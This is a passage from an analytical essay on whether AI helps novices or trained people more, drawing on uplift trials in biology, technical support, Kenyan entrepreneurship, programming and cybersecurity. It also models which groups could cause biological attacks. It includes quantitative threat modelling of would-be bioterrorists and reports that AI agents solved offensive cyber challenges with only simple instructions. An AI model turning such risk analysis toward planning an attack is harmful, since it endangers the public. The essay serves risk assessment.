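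Two months later, Anthropic reached what sounds like the opposite view. It wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that users with more expertise got more capability from the model on scientific tasks in chemistry. The evidence included a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet.

The two observations are compatible because "helps most" refers to the size of the gain and "more capability" refers to the quality of the result. An expert can get better answers than a beginner and still gain less, since the expert already knew more.

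In the same card, Anthropic describes an exercise that compared biologists with different amounts of relevant knowledge. Six people with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled at using language models. Their task was to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and three were general microbiologists.

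Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If so, the generalists gained more from the model. But the company didn't measure what either group could do without AI, so we don't know how large the specialists' advantage was to begin with. With only six teams, the result could also be luck. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five.

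When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, this time with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from details missing from the model's output. For example, they saw that combining several resistance genes involved a trade-off.

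Together, the two exercises suggest that AI narrows the gap between biologists with different specialities, at least when they are designing something on paper. They don't show that AI would do the same for complete beginners, because the generalists had doctorates in a neighbouring field and each had a partner to help with the AI.

The evidence from Mythos 5.1 also shows where training still helps. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The company also asked some of its own science fellows to test the model, and they reported that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that would produce useful answers. Novices in the laboratory seemed to lack these same two skills, judging advice and describing a problem.

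Most of these findings rest on the impressions of a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model's danger but notes that the tests with people may have involved fewer than ten experts. It also criticises the company for not asking a third party to check its biological and chemical findings.

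The experts didn't always agree with each other either. Two chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. With so few ratings, an average would depend heavily on which experts took part.

### In the laboratory

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 and trained biologists tried to improve a harmless cloning method. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes, the biologists tested them in the lab, and the model used the results to propose more. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

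Most of the improvement came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, one that biologists generally avoid because they consider the cells too fragile. A model could therefore help even experienced people by suggesting things they have learned not to try.

The project had no comparison group of similar scientists who spent the same time trying to improve the method without AI, so it was not an uplift trial. Such a group might have found the same change or a better one. OpenAI also limited the scientists to running the experiments, reporting results and answering clarifying questions, which gave them little chance to use their judgement. The project shows that a model can contribute useful ideas when skilled people do the bench work, but not how much those people gain by consulting it.

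When a robot repeated part of the work, the relative improvement was similar, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the human scientists. Lab skill still made a large difference when the instructions were the same. OpenAI thinks the robot's handling of liquids and cells and its temperature control need improvement.

By May 2026, researchers had published about eleven trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks. All the laboratory trials tested novices. No laboratory trial with trained biologists appears to have come out since, so researchers still haven't measured how much AI helps experts in the lab, the result that matters most for judging whether experts or novices gain more from a good troubleshooter.

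### Why experts are hard to study

Novices with no laboratory experience are fairly easy to recruit, and they all start with little skill. Experts are scarce, busy and expensive, and their experience varies widely. One may have spent three years growing cells and another twenty years studying a single virus. In a small trial with separate groups, the AI group could easily end up with better biologists by chance, and their better results would look like uplift from the AI.

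A crossover trial avoids this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half start with AI and half without, in case people improve with practice or get tired. The researchers also switch which task goes with AI, in case one is harder than the other.

This can greatly reduce the number of people needed. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, which will be high if good biologists do well on both. To measure the average gain equally precisely, a crossover trial needs this fraction of the participants in a trial with separate groups:

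(1 − ρ) / 2

If the correlation between each person's two scores (ρ) is 0.75, a trial that tests everyone in both conditions needs one eighth as many people as a trial with separate groups, so 20 experts give the same precision as 160. Even if the two scores were unrelated, it would need only half as many people, because each person is measured twice.

The main weakness is that people can't unlearn what AI has taught them. Suppose novices solve 10% of problems without AI and 20% with it, but those who start with AI learn enough to solve 16% on their own afterwards (these rates are invented). Their gain would appear to be 4 points instead of 10, and the average gain for all the novices would appear to be 7. Trained people probably have less to learn, so this error would make AI seem to help them more, relative to novices, than it does.

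Regular AI users could instead lead the trial to overstate how much AI helps. A biologist who now consults a model every day may be out of practice at working without one, and so do worse in the internet-only condition than they would have a few years ago. The trial would still measure how much worse that person does without AI, but this difference may be larger than the improvement AI originally gave them.

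### A trial that would measure the difference

The quickest way to fill part of the gap would be to add experts with AI to Zhang and colleagues' study, in which only the novices had AI. Researchers could give virologists the same 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and the same 90 minutes, and let them use AI on half the questions. This would show whether experts or novices gain more on written problems, but not in laboratory work, where trained people probably have their biggest advantage.

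A laboratory trial would need experts and novices to attempt the same repairs, with and without AI. Researchers could set up harmless experiments, plant one known fault in each and give participants a week to fix each one. Each person would attempt eight repairs, four with AI and the internet and four with only the internet. Half of each group would have AI for the first four weeks, and the other half for the last four. Scientists who didn't know who had used AI would check whether each experiment worked.

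Everyone would have to use the same model, with the same safeguards and the same training in how to use it. OpenAI's 2024 study shows how much doubt a difference between groups in these conditions can create. The trained group should be people who have done this type of experiment before, since a doctorate in another area of biology may not help much. A third group of biologists from other fields would show whether general training is enough.

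The repairs would also have to be easy enough that some novices succeed and hard enough that some trained people fail, and a small pilot could find such repairs. Timing each repair would show whether AI also saves time.

The main result would be the differential uplift in percentage points, published alongside all four success rates. The researchers should also report the first four weeks separately, because nobody would have switched conditions yet, so no learning from AI could carry over. That comparison would be less precise, but a result very different from the main one would suggest that the crossover had gone wrong.

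To estimate how large the trial would have to be, suppose, for illustration, that AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 20% and trained people's from 50% to 75%, a differential uplift of 15 points. If each person attempted one repair, the trial would need about 960 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With eight repairs each, it would need about 60 novices and 60 trained people. That is fewer than the 153 people in the Active Site trial, though it might need more if AI helps some individuals much more than others. Having each person attempt eight repairs means the trial needs fewer experts, but it doesn't reduce bench time, because the laboratory would still have to host about 960 repairs.

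The same trial could measure each stage of a repair separately. Researchers could give a model each participant's description of a fault and a specialist's description of the same fault, then compare how often each leads to the right diagnosis. They could read the conversations to see whether participants accepted correct advice. At the end, they could give every participant the correct fix for one or two extra experiments and ask them to carry it out. These measurements would replace the invented probabilities for novices and trained people, and would show whether a better model, better training in using it or more practice at the bench would help each group most.

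## Technical support, business advice and programming: who gained

Nobody has run such a trial in biology, but researchers in other fields have compared people with different skill levels. One of the largest studies was also about troubleshooting.

### Technical support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answer technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most work in the Philippines. Their customers run small businesses, and a typical chat lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong.

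In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of these agents a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The tool suggested replies during chats, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats.

Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, or about one extra problem every two hours, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The least skilled therefore gained more in both absolute and relative terms. The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted these agents or led them to send adequate replies when they could have written better ones.

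Overall, the tool mainly helped agents solve problems faster. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 82%, and this rise could be due to chance. Less skilled agents, however, did solve a larger share.

Managers decided who received the tool and when, so the study was not a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not yet have it. A pilot that gave the tool to a random half of about 50 agents had similar results.

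The tool shortened chats most, by 14%, when the problem was moderately rare. It shortened them by about 10% for the most common problems, which agents already knew how to solve, and by 11% for the rarest, for which it had less training data. After allowing for how common a problem was overall, it saved more time on problems the individual agent had seen less often. So the tool helped most with problems that were well covered in its training data but that the agent had rarely seen.

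The job also made most stages of a repair easy for a beginner. The customer described the fault in writing and could answer questions, and the tool read the conversation directly. The agent only had to send a message, and the customer tried the fix and reported back, often within minutes. In the four-stage formula, D and C were therefore high for all agents. They differed mainly in whether they knew the answer or what to ask next, and the tool could supply both.

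When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. This may be because they had seen how customers responded to the suggestions. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are rough.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but did not help them solve more problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the top agents. This supports the finding that the best workers have little to gain from such a tool, but it gives less reason to expect that weaker workers will fix more faults.

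### Business advice in Kenya

Business owners must choose for themselves which problem to work on, and may not learn for weeks whether a change has helped. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023. They randomly assigned about half to receive a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the rest to receive an online training guide.

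On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with it, and those in the stronger half did about 15% better. After correction for the number of tests, the evidence was stronger for the loss (P = 0.02) than for the gain (P = 0.09). The difference between the two groups was also significant (P = 0.02).

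In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers describe what the owners did. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, some of it generic and some more specific. The weaker owners more often cut their prices or spent more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new business. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their situation. For example, a cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and another entrepreneur found a backup power source for blackouts.

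In the four-stage formula, the difference lies mostly in A (accepting good advice) and R (rejecting bad advice). But the experiment randomized only access to the adviser, so it is much better evidence that the groups fared differently than of why they did. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had given a different explanation, that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. Columbia Business School reports that David Holtz, one of the researchers, also credits the stronger owners with knowing how to act on advice, which is closer to C.

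The weaker owners were not necessarily beginners. A business can do badly because of its location or a lack of cash, which may also leave its owner with fewer good options. Experience with AI doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the adviser's effect was not clearly different for people who already used ChatGPT every week.

### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they already knew. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026).

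That result is now out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger because the people who valued AI most were often missing from the data. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An independent analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The difference suggests that the missing tasks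 would have raised the estimate, and that experienced programmers have some idea of where AI will help.

More recent estimates are higher but harder to trust. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold increase a year earlier. METR's staff, who knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In July, METR analysed an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's contributors wrote. Code output is also a poor measure of the overall gain, because people divide their time differently when coding gets faster.

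METR's trials had no novices, so they can't show whether novices or experts gain more. Other evidence from programming is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote a small web server in half the time, and they list it among several studies in which less skilled workers gained most. The Kenyan study, however, cites evidence that the most experienced developers at Google benefit most from AI in their daily work. Writing a small program from scratch is a well-defined task with a standard answer, while changing a large existing system requires knowing what else the change might break.

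### Cybersecurity challenges

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that comes closer to a direct comparison. In the trial, which the team ran at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted multi-step practice challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds, including some experience of cybersecurity, but the study was about people below expert level.

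On the easiest challenge, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The speed results and most of the completion results were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder challenges, with or without AI.

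Novices gained most on the opening questions, a gain Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI gave them enough basic knowledge or motivation to continue, much as it helped novices get started in the Active Site laboratory trial. Refusals probably reduced the effect. Half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

These results also became outdated quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND retested the challenges with agents available in April 2026. The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers only had to give them simple instructions, which required no knowledge of cybersecurity, and deal with programs that had stopped responding.

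When a model can do the whole job, the user's ability to describe the problem, judge advice and carry it out matters much less. If novices could run the agents as easily as the researchers did, they would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Technical users would gain about as much on the hardest challenges, and less on those they could already solve. But RAND didn't test the agents with novices running them, and no defenders were trying to stop the agents.

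A hacking competition provides a larger but less reliable comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, and 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may reflect which teams chose it.

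The narrowing doesn't necessarily mean that the best teams gained less. According to Hack The Box, which runs the platform, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Teams near the top had little room to improve, and a smaller ratio can still mean a larger gain in points. The speed advantage was greatest at the top. The strongest AI teams were three to four times as fast as the strongest human teams, while AI teams as a whole were slightly slower than human teams.

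People with little experience can benefit from AI in cybersecurity too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts became more accurate at recognising phishing messages and network intrusions with a model's help. But when the model gave a definite answer that was wrong, it amplified their mistakes. The study had no experts for comparison.

### When each group gains more

These results suggest that novices gain most when the model supplies a complete fix for a problem it handles well and mistakes have minor consequences, and that trained people gain most when someone has to select, adapt and check the advice.

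The cost of a mistake matters because it determines how good a user's judgement has to be. Let p be the probability that the advice a user follows is right, b the benefit of following right advice, and c the cost of following wrong advice. Following advice pays off on average if:

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a right suggestion saves a support agent ten minutes and a wrong one wastes two. The agent saves time overall if more than about 17% of the suggestions they follow are right, so even someone with no judgement will probably do well. If a right suggestion saves a week and a wrong one wastes three weeks, at least 75% must be right to avoid a net loss. A novice who can't tell good advice from bad has to rely on the model being right that often, whereas a trained person can raise the percentage by rejecting some of the bad advice.

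But b is smaller for people who would have found the answer anyway. This explains why the best support agents gained nothing even though they were presumably good at judging suggestions.

| Study | What the model supplied | Cost of a wrong suggestion | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | A reply ready to send | Minutes | The least skilled |
| Kenyan businesses | A mixture of good and bad ideas | Lost income | The stronger owners |
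| METR's first programming trial | Code to check and adapt | Extra working time | Unknown, but experts lost time |
| RAND's trial with chatbots | Guidance through several steps | Some of an eight-hour limit | Novices, on the easiest challenge |
| Hacking competition | Agents that did much of the work | Minutes or hours | Lower-ranked teams on solve ratio, top teams on speed |

The support and Kenyan studies fit the pattern best, as expected, since the pattern comes largely from comparing them. Otis and colleagues make the same comparison, arguing that judgement matters little when suggestions are of similar quality but a great deal when some help and others harm. But the two studies also used different models, and the support tool had learned from the company's best workers, so a general chatbot might have helped the weakest support agents less.

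METR's first trial fits poorly with the claim that people with better judgement gain more. The programmers had to select, adapt and check the model's work, and they had the experience to do so, yet they lost time. Novices might have lost even more, so the trial doesn't contradict the claim, but it does show that good judgement doesn't guarantee a gain. When users already know most of the answer, checking the advice can take more time than the advice saves. The doctors who gained little from GPT-4's diagnoses also fit the claim poorly, because they had been trained to judge exactly this kind of advice.

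RAND's trial only partly fits this pattern. Its participants had to apply advice over several steps, which should have favoured the technical group, but the estimates on the easiest challenge favoured novices. The differences could be due to chance, or mistakes may have had such minor consequences that novices could try again. The competition results fit the pattern on the ratio of solve rates but not on speed.

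As models improve, they can also provide complete fixes for more problems. The harder RAND challenges required a skilled user in 2025 but very little from the user in 2026. A task that favours trained people can therefore come to favour novices in less than a year, at least when a computer can carry out every step.

### Long laboratory projects

Laboratory work includes both kinds of task. Many faults have well-known fixes, which a model could give a novice who describes the fault properly. Planning an experiment also involves desk work that an agent might soon do with little help. But the user still has to do the physical work, and may not find out for days whether the advice was right.

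This delay gives people far fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. A support agent who resolves two problems an hour sees about 80 results in a working week. Novices in the Active Site trial typically made three or four attempts at cell culture in eight weeks. The support agents who learned from their tool did so by trying its suggestions and seeing the results, a process that is much slower when each suggestion takes days to test.

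A failed experiment also may not show which decision was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues examined novices' notebooks and found that many novices were still using the wrong pieces of DNA in their last cloning attempt. The novices could have found this mistake without lab work by checking the sequences.

Small differences in checking add up over a long project. Suppose that a project depends on ten decisions, that a model gives the right advice on each 90% of the time, and that one uncaught mistake ruins the result. If a novice catches 20% of the mistakes before acting on them, the chance of getting through all ten decisions is about 43%. If a trained person catches 70%, it is about 74%. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the figures rise to about 85% and 94%. (The rates are invented, and the mistakes are independent.)

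In this example, the better model reduces the trained person's lead from 31 points to 9 because it leaves fewer mistakes to catch. It doesn't prevent mistakes at the bench, where a trained person would still have an advantage. 98% may also be hard to reach when the model depends on a novice's description, since advice that is right for the fault described can be wrong for the actual fault.

The pattern also depends on how a laboratory organises its work. Checking a small sample early can reveal a problem before it spoils everything that follows, which lowers c and limits the harm from poor judgement. A model could recommend such a check to someone who wouldn't have thought of it. The novice would still have to do the check properly and recognise a bad result, but this is easier than working out the cause, and a clear result would give the model better information for its next answer.

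## Lone novices, trained individuals and organised programmes

Knowing whether novices or trained people gain more from AI doesn't tell us which group becomes more dangerous. There are far more novices, and the two groups may also differ in how many of their members want to cause harm and how much harm they could do. If AI changes only people's chance of success, the expected harm it adds through one group is:

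N × I × G × H

N is the number of people in the group, I the share who would attempt an attack, G the percentage points that AI adds to their chance of success, and H the average harm from a success. Uplift studies measure only G. A group with a small G can still account for most of the added harm if N is large enough.

### A chain of steps

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. In the model, anyone planning a biological attack must pass a chain of independent steps, so their chances of passing each one multiply, as in the five-step example earlier.

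Each actor in the model has a certain amount of "power". The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, rising steeply from weak actors, who nearly always fail, to powerful ones, who nearly always pass. The number of actors follows a power law, so there are very many weak ones and very few powerful ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would still probably be behind it. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

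Suppose, for illustration, that a million amateurs, a thousand researchers and one government each make one attempt, with a 10%, 50% and 95% chance respectively of passing each step. With three steps, we would expect 1,000 successes from the amateurs, 125 from the researchers and about one from the government. With five steps, we would expect 31 from the researchers and 10 from the amateurs. With fifteen, the government has a 46% chance of success, the researchers have about a 3% chance of at least one success between them, and the amateurs have practically none.

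A model that made one of these steps almost certain to succeed for everyone would in effect remove it from the chain and shift the danger towards weaker actors. But this depends on the step. *Who Should We Fear More* also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on everybody. If an amateur could pass one step only once in a million tries, the million amateurs would produce about one success at most, however much AI helped with the other steps.

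Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism will spread in the real world is such a step, because nobody can work this out from its design and AI cannot replace the slow, expensive testing required. He concludes that only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe. He estimates, by reasoning and without measurements, that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones. His argument concerns new organisms with global effects, so it applies much less to known agents or smaller attacks.

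### Do trained people gain first?

Some people who follow this research think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Trained people know what to ask and can judge the answers, so they should be able to use each improvement in a model before novices can. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, the same models may have been helping more skilled people for years with the problems that were holding them back. If so, a company that waits for that result will act too late.

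Others reply that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. America has about 300 million people, of whom about 200,000 have doctorates in biology. That makes 300 ill-intentioned novices and 0.2 ill-intentioned biology PhDs, and the difference in numbers may outweigh the PhDs' better chance of success.

Both arguments could be right, since the first is about when the danger begins and the second is about how large it becomes. The evidence for the first is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the two groups used different models. Among technical support agents, the least skilled gained most, and gained straight away. Trained people seem most likely to gain first on long practical projects, where much of the work is judging advice and carrying it out.

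A year-long trial with experts might also give little warning if laboratory work changed as quickly as cybersecurity has. Almost everyone failed RAND's harder cybersecurity challenges in a trial that ended in January 2026, but AI agents could complete all of them by April.

The five-step example can be used to test the reply about numbers. In that example, AI raised a novice's chance of getting each step right from 40% to 60%, and a trained person's from 80% to 92%. Multiplying each group's gain by the number of ill-intentioned people in it gives the extra successes to expect if all of them make one attempt:

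| Steps in the project | Extra successes among 300 novices | Extra successes among 0.2 biology PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| 17 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.035 |

AI adds more successes among novices than among PhDs in projects of up to about 18 steps, and more among PhDs in longer ones. In a five-step project, AI raises a PhD's chance of success by nearly five times as many percentage points as a novice's, but novices account for about 300 times as many extra successes because they far outnumber PhDs.

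The example shows that the group that gains more per person can contribute less to the total, and that this can reverse as a project gets longer. The number 18 depends on the invented success rates and on what counts as a step, since two easy steps could also be counted as one harder step.

### Unequal intent, fixed barriers and severity

The calculation assumes that novices and PhDs are equally likely to want to cause harm. Righetti (2025) doubts this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. He estimates that 0.3 per million people with laboratory-based biology doctorates would seriously attempt to turn a virus into a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 per million among everyone else. He argues that biologists are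 more aware that such a weapon is possible, and that people are more likely to try something if they expect to succeed.

If intent is ten times as common among PhDs as among novices, PhDs overtake novices at 13 steps instead of 18, and if it is thirty times as common, at 10. Righetti's rates are also far below one in a million, but lowering everyone's intent shrinks both columns of the table by the same factor and doesn't change which group is ahead.

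These rates are guesses, and Righetti's ranges for PhDs and graduates run from a tenth of each estimate to ten times as much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill clearly don't want to use it for an attack.

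Intent could also change as attacks become easier. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, jefftk argues that a few people with extreme aims would have no interest in a small attack but might act if they thought they could kill everyone. We could then learn little about them from the historical record, because they have never had a reason to try. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* similarly attributes most of the risk to terrorism, arguing that many people and groups would be motivated if the technology were widely available.

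Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, doubts that an angry loner would choose biology when buying a gun is so much easier. AI might not change that preference. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* notes that AI's help with planning makes conventional attacks easier too.

AI does little to ease some parts of a project, such as getting access to equipment and premises. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that these fixed barriers keep an unskilled person's chances very low whatever a model contributes. Someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance to 70% at two of the steps, the total would still be only about 1.5%, and raising it at all seven would bring the total to about 8%. Olvera expects something closer to the first case,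 because most of the steps are physical. But even a 1.5% chance is worrying if enough people try.

Barriers of this kind probably stop novices more often than trained people, who may already work in a suitable laboratory. If the project in the table also has one barrier that AI doesn't affect, and 1% of novices and 50% of PhDs get past it, the PhDs overtake the novices at nine steps. If the PhDs are also ten times as likely as the novices to have harmful intent, they overtake them at five steps, and the novices' numbers no longer give them the overwhelming advantage they seemed to have in the table.

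Successes also differ in how much harm they do. For the two groups to add equal harm, a PhD's success would have to be about 300 times as harmful as a novice's at five steps, but only about three times as harmful at 15 steps. A factor of 300 is possible, because attacks could range from a handful of deaths to a pandemic. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could give ordinary people with bad intentions the intelligence they lack, and could let experts do damage on a larger scale than before.

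### People with some training

Comparing complete beginners with people who have doctorates leaves out everyone in between, such as science graduates who have done some laboratory work. In the invented four-stage example earlier, AI raised a novice's success rate by 7 percentage points and a trained person's by 28. Someone whose probabilities were all halfway between theirs would gain about 16 points.

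This group is also large. Righetti's figures imply that about 11 million working-age Americans have science or technology degrees, so one in a million would be 11 people. If AI raised their chance of success at each step from 60% to 76%, halfway between the other two groups, they would account for more extra successes than either novices or PhDs in any project of 15 to 21 steps. PhDs overtake novices within that range, so comparing only those two groups would leave out the one with the most extra successes.

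Righetti reaches a similar conclusion using estimates instead of invented numbers. He considers only attacks meant to start an epidemic by lone actors, whom he defines as up to five people not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. He compares the present risk with the risk in a future where AI can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. The last two rows of this table come from multiplying his central estimates, including those of how many people would get past practical obstacles outside the laboratory.

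| | Biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could recreate a known virus now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share who could do so in the AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Share of the risk now | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of the risk in the AI scenario | 18% | 63% | 19% |

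PhDs gain 20 points in this scenario and graduates gain 10, so differential uplift favours the PhDs. Graduates still account for about 70% of the added risk because there are more than a hundred times as many of them. Righetti also assumes that intent doubles among graduates and everyone else once success looks more likely. If intent stayed the same, graduates would still account for about 60% of the added risk.

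He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The ranges are very wide: 0.02% to 1.4% now and 0.15% to 13% in the AI scenario. The median estimates from six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records, who made their own estimates, were 0.1% and 0.6%.

Righetti chose the threshold of a 10-point gain among graduates for a hypothetical trial in which participants have three months to recreate an influenza virus. The closest real result is from Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, where the largest plausible gain on a simpler sequence of tasks was about 7 points. The models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have fallen short of the threshold, at least for people with almost no practical experience. Graduates with more laboratory experience, whom Hong's trial excluded, might have gained more.

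Persistence could matter as much as skill. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that about a third of people who put at least a month into such a project would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The specialists he surveyed thought graduates had less than a 1% chance of succeeding in three months and a 7% chance in a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who continue for a year.

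If AI let someone do a year's work in six months, about twice as many people would last long enough to finish, even if nobody's final success rate changed. Saving time therefore matters more for an impatient amateur than it might appear from the laboratory trials, where AI's clearest benefits were a quicker start and fewer attempts.

### What forecasters make of a trial with novices

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people how much a result like Hong and colleagues' should change estimates of risk. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. All 77 predicted the trial's results before they were known. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028,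 by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage.

Most forecasters expected novices to do better than they did. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that specialists exaggerate how hard their work is for beginners.

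The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial with newer models had a different result. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% of those without AI), and 1.3% if half did. So a fivefold improvement in novices' success would roughly double the estimated risk.

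These answers are roughly what we would expect if about 0.2 percentage points of the risk had nothing to do with novices and the rest rose in proportion to novices' success rate, which would give 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2% for the three cases. If so, accidents, governments and trained people would account for about two-thirds of the risk when few novices succeed, and novices would account for most of it when half of them do. But the medians combine answers from people with very different views, so few of the forecasters may have reasoned this way. Some may have treated novices' success as a sign that the same models would also help experts.

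After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11% in a 2030 trial. Those predictions could be much too low, because Parry and colleagues note that AI has recently improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

### Two attacks by trained people

People who think trained individuals are the greater danger often point to two cases. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax for the US Army. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose failed anthrax attack came up earlier, had members with scientific training. According to Righetti, it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction and failed several times with biological agents before turning to sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1995 sarin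 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

These cases show that trained people have tried, but we can't infer from them what novices would do with a capable model, because before AI almost nobody without training could have got far enough to appear in the record.

They also differ in how much a troubleshooting model would probably have added. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he already had the skills, the material and the laboratory, so he would have learned little from a model. Aum's members might have gained a great deal from one, as discussed earlier. David Manheim, who works on biological risk, told Transformer that even the sarin attack was less deadly than it could have been because the cult planned the release badly.

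The letters also allow a rough check on Righetti's estimate of intent. If America has had about 200,000 biology PhDs at any one time in the 25 years since, there has been one deadly attack in 5 million person-years, or 0.2 per million PhDs a year. This is close to Righetti's 0.3, but one case can't establish a rate, and the letters were not an attempt to start an epidemic.

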